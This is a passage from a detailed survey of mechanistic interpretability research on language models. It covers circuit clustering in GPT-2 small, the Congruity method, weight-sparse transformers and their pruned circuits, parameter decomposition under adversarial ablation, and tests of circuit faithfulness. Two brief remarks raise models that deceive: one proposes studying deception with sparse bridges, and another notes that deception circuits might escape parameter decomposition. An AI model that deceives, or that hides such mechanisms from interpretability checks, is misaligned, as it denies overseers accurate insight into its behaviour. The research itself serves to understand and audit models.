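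On the indirect object task, the circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clusters, one for prompts in which the correct name comes first and one for prompts in which it comes second, such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The circuits in Pythia-160M formed smaller clusters, grouped by the wording of the prompts instead.

Both clusters in GPT-2 small include head 9.9, one of the Name Mover Heads, but it receives different information in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that signal can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about the sentence's structure. So the same head takes part in what seem to be two different mechanisms, which is the reverse of phantom specialization.

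What the signals mean is uncertain because a language model both wrote and judged their descriptions. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had descriptions that fit better than chance in a statistical test. Franco and colleagues also didn't test whether the circuit from one cluster works on prompts from the other. Chen and colleagues split the task by name order to find circuits without the three-edge chain, and Franco and colleagues' result still suggests that this split follows a real division in GPT-2 small.

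### Comparing algorithms without describing them

The experiments above compare circuits inside one model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) studies how to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. In the paper, an interpretation is a description of an algorithm, and an implementation is any model that the description fits. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. This definition compares whole sets of implementations, so it doesn't matter that many different circuits fit the same interpretation.

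Nobody can list every implementation, so their method, Congruity, uses a sample:

1. Make variants of both models by changing components outside their circuits. These changes shouldn't affect how the models do the task.
2. Compare a variant of model 1 with another variant of model 1 and with a variant of model 2. The distance between two variants is small if a linear transformation can turn the activations of each into those of the other.
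3. Score 1 if the two variants of model 1 are at least as close to each other as to model 2's variant, and 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same starting from model 2, repeat all the steps *n* times and add up the scores to get *s*.

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If the models share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its own model's variant than to the other model's about half the time. The two scores in each round then add up to about 1, and congruity is close to 1. If variants are always closer to their own model's, the scores add up to 2 and congruity is 0.

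Sun and Toneva first tested this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and made 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same algorithm had high congruity with one another. The four algorithms that sort the list had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that count.

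On the indirect object task, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. The low score between families agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in them. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if their algorithms were the same.

The method can show that a small model probably uses the same algorithm as a large one, in which case researchers could study the small one instead. They can't use it to identify the algorithm or to choose between competing circuits in the same model. They also need to know which components lie outside the circuit, so a mistake in the original circuit could produce variants that no longer use the same algorithm.

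### One mechanism or several?

The word-frequency experiments suggest that each search returns a different sample of the same mechanism. This is perhaps unsurprising, because copying a rare word shouldn't require different steps from copying a common one. Other changes to the prompt may require different steps.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* applies a similar transfer test to 136 pairs of task variants, which differ in complexity, grammar or subject matter. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that two mechanisms partly overlap. In 7 pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant, which is the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. Edge overlap was a poor guide to these outcomes, with a median of 54% when both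 circuits transferred, 55% when one did and 45% when neither did.

The study also shows that a single circuit can contain several mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on a mixture of addition and entity binding examples preserved 92% of the model's logit difference on addition and 70% on entity binding. Circuits found on either task alone failed on the other. Grouping examples with similar attribution scores before searching for circuits separated the tasks, and mostly separated the variants in the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than grouping examples at random.

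Transfer tests can't settle the question when two circuits come from the same prompts, as circuits A and B in GPT-2 small do, because both already work on those prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that researchers would have to ablate multiple circuits to show that a model has several independent pathways.

A simpler test is to remove one circuit and search for another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. The second search found almost nothing in any of four models. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit, but a backup might still be spread over many edges or need some of the removed edges.

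A better test would separate the edges unique to A, the edges unique to B and the edges they share. Researchers would remove each group from the intact model, preferably with resample ablation to limit the disruption, and then remove both unique groups together. If the model still worked after losing any single group but failed after losing both unique groups, that would be strong evidence for two separate pathways. If it failed without the shared edges, A and B would both depend on those edges, which could be the main mechanism or just some processing that both need.

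Two separate pathways could perform the same computation. To check, researchers could copy an intermediate result, such as which name occurs twice, from one pathway into the other on a different prompt. If the model's answer changed to match the copied result, the pathways would share at least that step.

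## Models trained with few connections

A dense model such as GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections that a circuit could include, which may be one reason a search can find so many circuits that work. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training models with few connections. Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw on a whiteboard. In February 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the work and found that a circuit can be small and easy to read but work differently from the model it came from.

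### Training with most weights at zero

The models have nearly the same design as GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero at the end. Setting weights to zero removes connections altogether, unlike the mild sparsity penalties tested on small networks.

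A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, where each channel is one number in the list the model keeps for each token. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels. It also allows much finer circuits. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, by contrast, consists of whole attention heads, each with thousands of weights.

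### Pruning a model to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to tell whether a variable is a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` comes next. They then searched for the smallest circuit for each task:

1. Give each node a trainable mask value. If the value is positive, the node stays. Otherwise, its activation is fixed at its average over the training text.
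2. Train the mask values, and leave the model's weights alone, to minimise the task error plus a penalty for each node kept.
3. Find the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.
4. Rescale the circuit's logits, because pruning often makes its outputs too confident or not confident enough.

Each circuit has to use the same nodes on every prompt and at every token. At any given loss, circuits from a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that predicted code equally well.

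The circuits are sufficient for their tasks, but this is weak evidence because the search selected them for sufficiency. The test of necessity is more informative because the search did not optimise for its result. When Gao and colleagues ablated a circuit, the model did much worse on that circuit's task, which shows that the chosen nodes matter in the full model too.

### Closing a quotation mark

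A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with a single one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron has a positive effect for double marks and a negative one for single marks.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark, ignoring the text in between.
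3. The same head copies the second signal to the last token.
4. A positive value there raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

This claim covers both where the computation happens and what algorithm it follows, and a person can check it weight by weight. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, removing leftover nodes by hand and using activation patching to check their descriptions. They chose these three because they looked simple, so most other circuits are probably harder to read.

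In their account, the head's query at the last token is always the same and matches quotation marks. They also tested this simplification by fixing the query at a constant over all the training text, which raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token. Removing the query raised it by 0.000147, so the constant accounts for about 82% of what the query contributes.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text. The circuit explains how the model closes strings, but not everything those components do.

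### The cost of sparsity

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent this. In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" but accepts it because weight sparsity guarantees that few components interact.

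When the total number of weights is fixed, sparser models have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train frontier models this way. In their plain-language account, they write that they hope to eventually build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

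### Bridges to a dense model

To explain existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges to a dense one. At each layer, a bridge translates activations between the two models in both directions. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translations. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through.

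They tried this on a pair of four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. When they used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, its probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to the representation of whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

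These experiments show that a bridge can connect the two models' representations of the type of quotation mark. The same result could occur if the models shared only this one intermediate value, so the experiments don't establish that the dense model uses the other steps of the sparse circuit. Gao and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They suggest, among other things, training bridged sparse models only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model.

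### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained smaller models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of the indirect object task, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The main result mostly replicated. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks, and two of the three did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable.

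Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after "when leo went to the woods" and "when" after "when rita went to the woods." Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But the method still produced a small circuit for a rule the model had no reason to learn.

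The circuits for the real tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name, which is how one would expect the model to find the right pronoun. The pronoun circuit includes this head but none of the nodes that direct its attention, so in the circuit it attends to every token equally. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone who read only the circuit would miss the head's attention to the name, an important step in the full model.

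Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. In one circuit, a node distinguishes questions from statements and lowers the logit of the question mark. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't depend on whether the sentence is a question. Another node represents the gender of the first name in the circuit but not in the full model. An accurate description of these nodes in the circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model.

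### Seventy-seven circuits for one task

Drori's version of the indirect object task uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every sentence used for pruning, one name is male and the other is female, so two rules give the right answer:

- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that is the opposite of the second name's gender.

The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him", which is right, and the second gives "her". The full model was right on 89% of prompts with opposite genders and 81% with the same gender, so it must mainly use the first rule.

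Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, which means they had the second rule. All 77 did well on the task, but a researcher who pruned only once could easily have found a rule that the model mostly doesn't use.

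The second rule might already have a small influence on the full model's answers, since the model does slightly worse when the genders match. Pruning could then turn this small influence into a complete circuit. Drori found one way this might happen. Transformers rescale their activations to a standard size, and pruning makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Fixing the scale at the full model's values produced much larger circuits. It also improved answers to same-gender prompts in a larger model but worsened them in a smaller one, so it isn't a complete solution.

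### What the replication applies to

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and says that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. There were also several differences between the two studies:

| | Gao and colleagues | Drori |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Python code | simple stories in English |
| Layers | eight in most experiments | two |
| Nonzero weights in sparse models | as few as about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 64 to 1 in 500 |
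| Tasks | 20 | 3 |
| Ablation used in pruning | mean | zero |

The type of ablation could matter most. Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, which work more like the full model. With mean ablation, the pronoun circuit had about 100 nodes. One commenter on the post had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits, so the effect on circuit size seems to depend on the models.

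The quote-closing circuit has better support than the circuits that failed Drori's tests. Researchers checked its nodes by hand with patching experiments, and ablating it damages the full model. But this necessity test alone would not have caught every problem Drori found, because a node can be important in the full model while doing a different job there than in the circuit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a lenient test. In early experiments, they found it much harder to get circuits that still worked when the excluded nodes took values from other inputs.

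### Choosing ablations at random or by an adversary

A commenter on Drori's post who works on another method of decomposing networks had seen similar failures. The commenter's explanation was that a search that can ablate many nodes at once can choose important nodes whose effects cancel out.

For example, suppose the right answer leads by 1 and two nodes outside the circuit affect this lead. Node A adds 5 and node B subtracts 5. Ablating both leaves the lead at 1, so the search can discard them as irrelevant. But ablating only A changes the lead to −4, and the model gives the wrong answer.

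The commenter therefore recommends ablating only some of the excluded nodes, chosen either at random or by an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging choice. A circuit passes only if it still works whichever excluded nodes are left running. Random choices would often catch a simple case like A and B, and an adversary can also find rare combinations that they are likely to miss.

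### Parameter decomposition

This idea comes from parameter decomposition, which breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix *W* approximately as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one direction of the incoming activations (*v*) and writes to one direction of the output (*u*). It can spread over several neurons or attention heads, so the method doesn't depend on these being the right units. Training optimizes the subcomponents so that the model needs only a few of them on any one token.

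To decide which ones it needs, a second network gives each subcomponent an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent always stays at full strength. If *g* is 0, it can have any strength, and the model's output should hardly change. A pair like A and B would fail this test, so the method would have to count both as important.

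*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. The paper's replacement chooses *r* at random. The newest version, introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), also lets an adversary choose *r*. The paper applies this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and finds about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model uses an average of 205 per token.

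### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues used the decomposition to compare pruning methods. In "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" after "lost" with probability 0.586. They searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction under three kinds of ablation, then tested each result with an adversarial attack.

| How the search ablated the other subcomponents | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" under attack |
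|---|---|---|
| all at once | 6 | below 0.0005 |
| at random | 14 | below 0.0005 |
| at random and by an adversary | 150 | 0.443 |

The circuit of six is easy to read. One pathway carries the female gender of "princess" to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost", after which a pronoun is likely. By itself, the circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. It also works on "The lady lost her crown". But it leaves out whatever makes the full model less certain and suppresses other words.

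The two pathways are probably real, since they are also the strongest ones in the circuit of 150 subcomponents. But that doesn't mean the other subcomponents don't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150, so nobody has fully understood the more faithful circuit.

A second example supports the adversarial test more directly, because it compares the circuit with the intact model. After "< u , v", the full model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and removing certain attention subcomponents in layer 1 lowers this to 0.015. In the circuit with everything else fully ablated, removing them leaves the probability at about 1, so this simpler test misses a step that the model depends on. When an adversary chooses the ablations, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

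No circuit can be expected to survive an unlimited attack. The KL divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 optimisation steps, and 40.2 after 320. Some of this may come from flaws in the decomposition. But a strong enough adversary can also break a good explanation by combining small random effects in parts of the model that are normally inactive. One safeguard is to make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't exploit the noise in each one. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general answer to how strong the adversary should be, but suggest testing against the ablations that researchers would realistically want to make.

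The method could also have trouble with some of the mechanisms that matter most for alignment. A commenter on the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that circuits behind deception might be active on a large share of tokens, while the method looks for parts that the model uses only occasionally. The reply is that the method did find subcomponents that the model uses on nearly every token, such as those that attend to the previous word. It would struggle only if many circuits in the same layer were almost always active, since it would then have little basis for separating them.

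### Interpreting one weight at a time

If the pruning is at fault, sparse training needs support from evidence that doesn't depend on pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) provide some evidence of this kind in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They change one weight and leave the rest of the model in place, which avoids the risk of creating a new mechanism by removing most of the model.

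For each nonzero weight they sampled, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules to describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. With *L* as the model's loss,

recovery = 1 − (*L* with the weight kept only where the rule applies − *L* of the full model) / (*L* without the weight − *L* of the full model)

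A recovery of 100% means that the weight matters only where the rule applies. A reverse test kept the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover little. A weight counted as interpretable if recovery was at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the reverse test, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest count included only weights whose rules held reliably across ten new samples of text.

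| Model | Interpretable on the text used to write the rule | Interpretable across new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The most useful comparison is between Drori's two models, because both learned from the same text. It suggests that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, even if the pruning can mislead. For instance, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights matter for different kinds of numbers, such as those with one, two or three digits.

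Most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule, perhaps partly because the rules describe only nearby tokens and can't express something like "inside an open string". The percentages also varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Removing one weight at a time can also miss weights whose role others can fill.

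### Sparse parts for existing models

A cheaper alternative to sparse training is to rewrite the weights of a dense model after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can ablate these units like any others. The method reached the same accuracy as competing methods with less than 1% of the data they used. On models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B, circuits made of these units passed the same tests of sufficiency and necessity with fewer edges than the competing methods' circuits. In the largest model, however, the researchers replaced only one matrix.

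In GPT-2 small, all 48 attention and MLP matrices were replaced with sparse ones, and the nonzero values were then fine-tuned. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights (a loss of 3.44 compared with 3.45). This took 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch.

The two models' circuits were similar on two of four tasks. On the indirect object task and a code documentation task, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuit did no harm or even helped slightly, while ablating the rewritten model's circuit hurt performance, as expected. This seems to conflict with the necessity result in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, but the sparse-trained model here was very different from that paper's, with about 32% of its weights nonzero and no limit on active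 neurons. The researchers also chose its circuits with attribution scores instead of trained masks, and measured necessity as the drop in the logit difference, which can't be large if the model was already poor at the task.

Yan and colleagues compare each circuit with the rewritten model, so their scores are weak evidence about the original unless the rewriting is accurate. A matrix can also be written as a product of two others in many ways. Yan and colleagues tried two exact factorizations as controls, and both needed more edges than the sparse version. That is a good reason to prefer sparse units for readability, but it doesn't show that the original model computes with them. Sparsity also doesn't guarantee a simpler computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

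### Are small circuits unique and faithful?

Training a model to have few connections doesn't guarantee a unique circuit. Gao and colleagues found that one attention layer in their bracket-counting model partly repeats the work of the layer before it, and they removed the copy mainly to simplify the explanation. They considered the redundancy harmless, and it probably is, but a search for the circuit could have kept either copy.

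*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built for testing interpretability methods and reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts. In 14 cases, the circuit alone reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word, but removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11. For some prompts, the rest of the model still gave the right word much of its original probability, which suggests that other pathways also produce it.

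*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes checking parameter decomposition by running searches from different random starting points, which should arrive at similar circuits if the mechanisms are identifiable. Drori's 77 runs fail this check because they led to different rules. The quote-closing circuit has stronger support because the model does badly without it, which is evidence against a complete backup elsewhere. The circuit is therefore a good explanation of one simple behaviour, but this result doesn't prove that another search would find the same 12 nodes.

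Small size is also a poor sign that a circuit is faithful, because a lenient test can let a circuit pass with fewer parts. Drori's pronoun circuit had about 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation, and the circuit for "her" grew from 6 subcomponents to 150 when it had to withstand an adversary. Sparse training probably makes a model's parts easier to read, but a researcher who selects the smallest circuit that gets the right answer may favor circuits whose flaws the test doesn't detect.

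## Checking a circuit against the whole model

The circuits in Drori's replication scored well on their tasks, but many of them followed a rule that the full model mostly doesn't use. A good score can mislead in several other ways, and a test that detects one kind of failure often misses the rest.

### Six choices behind one score

To measure faithfulness, most researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much the model's output changes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, point out that this leaves six choices open:

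| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | whole heads and MLP layers, neurons, sparse features |
| Unit to ablate | nodes, edges, longer branches |
| Replacement value | zero, the mean, the value on another input, noise |
| Token positions | every token or only certain ones |
| Direction | put corrupted activations into a clean run, or clean ones into a corrupted run |
| Set to ablate | the circuit or the rest of the network |

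A comparison of well-known circuit studies found that each differed from all the others in at least one choice of method, so a score of 90% in one paper may mean something different from 90% in another.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, show how large the effect can be. They scored circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small with

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

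where *m* is the average lead of the right name over the wrong one, and the empty circuit is the network with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit's average lead equals the full model's. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues scored 0.956 with mean ablation but only 0.644 with resample ablation. Optimal ablation, which learns the constant replacement values that keep the output closest to the full model's, gave 0.906.

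Neither mean nor resample ablation always gives circuits better scores than the other. Circuits from Edge Pruning scored 1.002 with resample ablation but 1.486 with mean ablation, which means they preferred the right name much more strongly than the model does under mean ablation. The researchers had chosen the size of these circuits by their resample scores, which may be why the circuits look best with resample ablation.

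A second kind of ablation can also show that an explanation is wrong. It did so for the 12 neurons that seemed to help a model recall capitals but had nearly the same activations on every question.

### Averages and the worst prompts

Suppose that in the full model the right name leads by 5 on one prompt and trails by 1 on another, so the model gets the second prompt wrong. A circuit in which the right name leads by 2 on both prompts has the same average lead. It would get a perfect score even though it doesn't match the model's lead on either prompt and gives a different answer on the second.

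KL divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative, so differences can't cancel. But the average can still be low if the circuit fails badly on only a few prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore looked for the prompts on which a circuit diverges most from the full model. They tested the indirect object circuit, the circuit for choosing a later year, and a circuit that helps a small code model continue a docstring, the text that documents a Python function. The indirect object and docstring circuits behaved differently from the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

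Such a search shows only how poorly the circuit matches the model on the sampled prompts. Ruling out a worse mismatch on other prompts would require a formal guarantee that covers all inputs.

### Six circuits under statistical tests

A circuit's score also has to be compared with something. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the usual claims about circuits into five statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be very unlikely were it true. In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the test doesn't reject that hypothesis. In the last two, the null hypothesis describes an unremarkable circuit, so a circuit passes if the test rejects it.

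| Test | Null hypothesis | Result that favours the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit does better than the full model on about half of the prompts (40% to 60%). | keep the null |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the network's score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score on it. | keep the null |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing at least 90% of random edges that the researchers added as padding. | keep the null for every edge |
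| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time. | reject the null |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time. | reject the null |

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from models whose weights a compiler had written to carry out a known program, so the researchers knew the correct circuit. The other four came from trained transformers and included the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence.

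| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled: find the proportion of one token | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests. The two circuits that failed every test are the only two from GPT-2 small. The others come from much smaller transformers, so the difference may be partly due to the models rather than the quality of the research.

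The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that does very slightly better than the model on 90% of prompts therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. This makes failing the test weaker evidence against a circuit than failing the independence test, which shows that the rest of the network still carries information about the task. Passing can also mean that there was too little data to reveal a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

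The circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The indirect object and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, probably because a random circuit of that size still lacks some edges the task needs. Ablating any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could include edges from anywhere in the model, ablating the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

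With resample ablation, but not zero ablation, ablating the whole network did less damage on the indirect object and later-year tasks than ablating only the circuit. This may be because resampling everything gives the model's ordinary response to the corrupted prompt, while resampling only the circuit mixes two prompts and can push the answer the wrong way. A large drop in performance after ablation is therefore not enough to show that the circuit contains the mechanism.

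The minimality test also let Shi and colleagues remove about half of the edges in the later-year circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

None of these tests separately measures agreement on the prompts that the model gets wrong. On prompts that the model gets right, a circuit that does the task by a different method will still agree with it, because both give the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly and measured how often the circuit gives the model's answer in each group. To match the model on a prompt that the model gets wrong, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer.

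They used the indirect object task, the docstring task and six combinations of model and task from a public benchmark. The benchmark tasks were subtraction and two sets of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-2 small makes few mistakes on the indirect object task, so they generated 100,000 test prompts to obtain 884. With mean ablation, the circuits scored as follows:

| Circuit | Size | *F* | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
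|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

A circuit that always chose the right name would get 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, and these circuits come fairly close to that. Even the EAP-IG circuit, which contains a fifth of the model's edges, fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. All three automatic methods searched for circuits that match the model's full predictions, so their objective doesn't explain the gap. Under resample ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6% of the mistakes, but it also agreed with the model less often where the model is right (91.2%).

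Mistakes are rare on this task, so they might have little influence on which edges a search keeps. But the gap also appeared on the harder set of science questions, where Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples in the search data. A circuit with 1% of the edges gave the model's answer on 80.3% of the questions the model got right and 54.4% of those it got wrong. Giving mistakes half the total weight in an ACDC search on the indirect object task raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

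A better explanation for some of the gaps is that models are often unsure when they are wrong, and a small disturbance can change a close decision. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that the model gave by an equally small margin. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all correct answers, 46.7% of the close correct answers and 54.9% of the mistakes. In this case, the circuit was bad at close decisions whether the model was right or wrong. On the indirect object task, however, a gap between mistakes and equally close correct answers remained for every circuit and every kind of ablation.

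The docstring results show why agreement on the model's correct answers and agreement on its mistakes both matter. Switching the manual circuit from mean to resample ablation narrowed the gap between them from 41 percentage points to 8, but mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%. An EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct answers, so compact circuits can retain the model's mistakes.

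### What the indirect object circuit leaves out

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that cause the mistakes the manual circuit fails to reproduce. They started from that circuit and searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one kind of position in the sentence. The search rewarded agreement on the model's mistakes and penalised extra parts and lost agreement on correct answers. It selected 63 additions, which more than tripled the circuit's size.

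On 26,000 new prompts with 225 mistakes, agreement on the mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Two controls make it unlikely that the additions helped just by making the circuit less accurate:

- Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes.
- Adding a constant to the score of the repeated name, with the constant set to cost the same number of correct answers, reproduced only 20%.

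The larger circuit reproduced 137 of the model's mistakes that the original circuit did not, and patching showed what causes many of them. In the larger circuit, information about the object in the sentence changes the signal that the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Mover Heads. Copying only that changed signal into the original circuit produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. When the added heads received information from a sentence in which "snack" replaced the original object, such as "bone", the larger circuit gave the right name on 107 of them.

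A second cause is that five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the first mention of the right name, which makes some Name Mover Heads attend to it less. This change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes.

The object affects which name GPT-2 small predicts, although the three-step algorithm doesn't use it. The algorithm is still a good account of how the model usually succeeds, but the original circuit explains little about why the model sometimes fails. Even a circuit that makes the same mistakes as the model may not explain them correctly, since it could reach the same wrong answer by another route. This case study also covers only one task in one small model.

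### Two steps that look like one

Attribution graphs raise a different problem because they describe a substitute model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that the substitute can give the right outputs while skipping steps that the original model takes. The researchers demonstrated this on a network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked.

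The network has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and tests whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Its first layer computes

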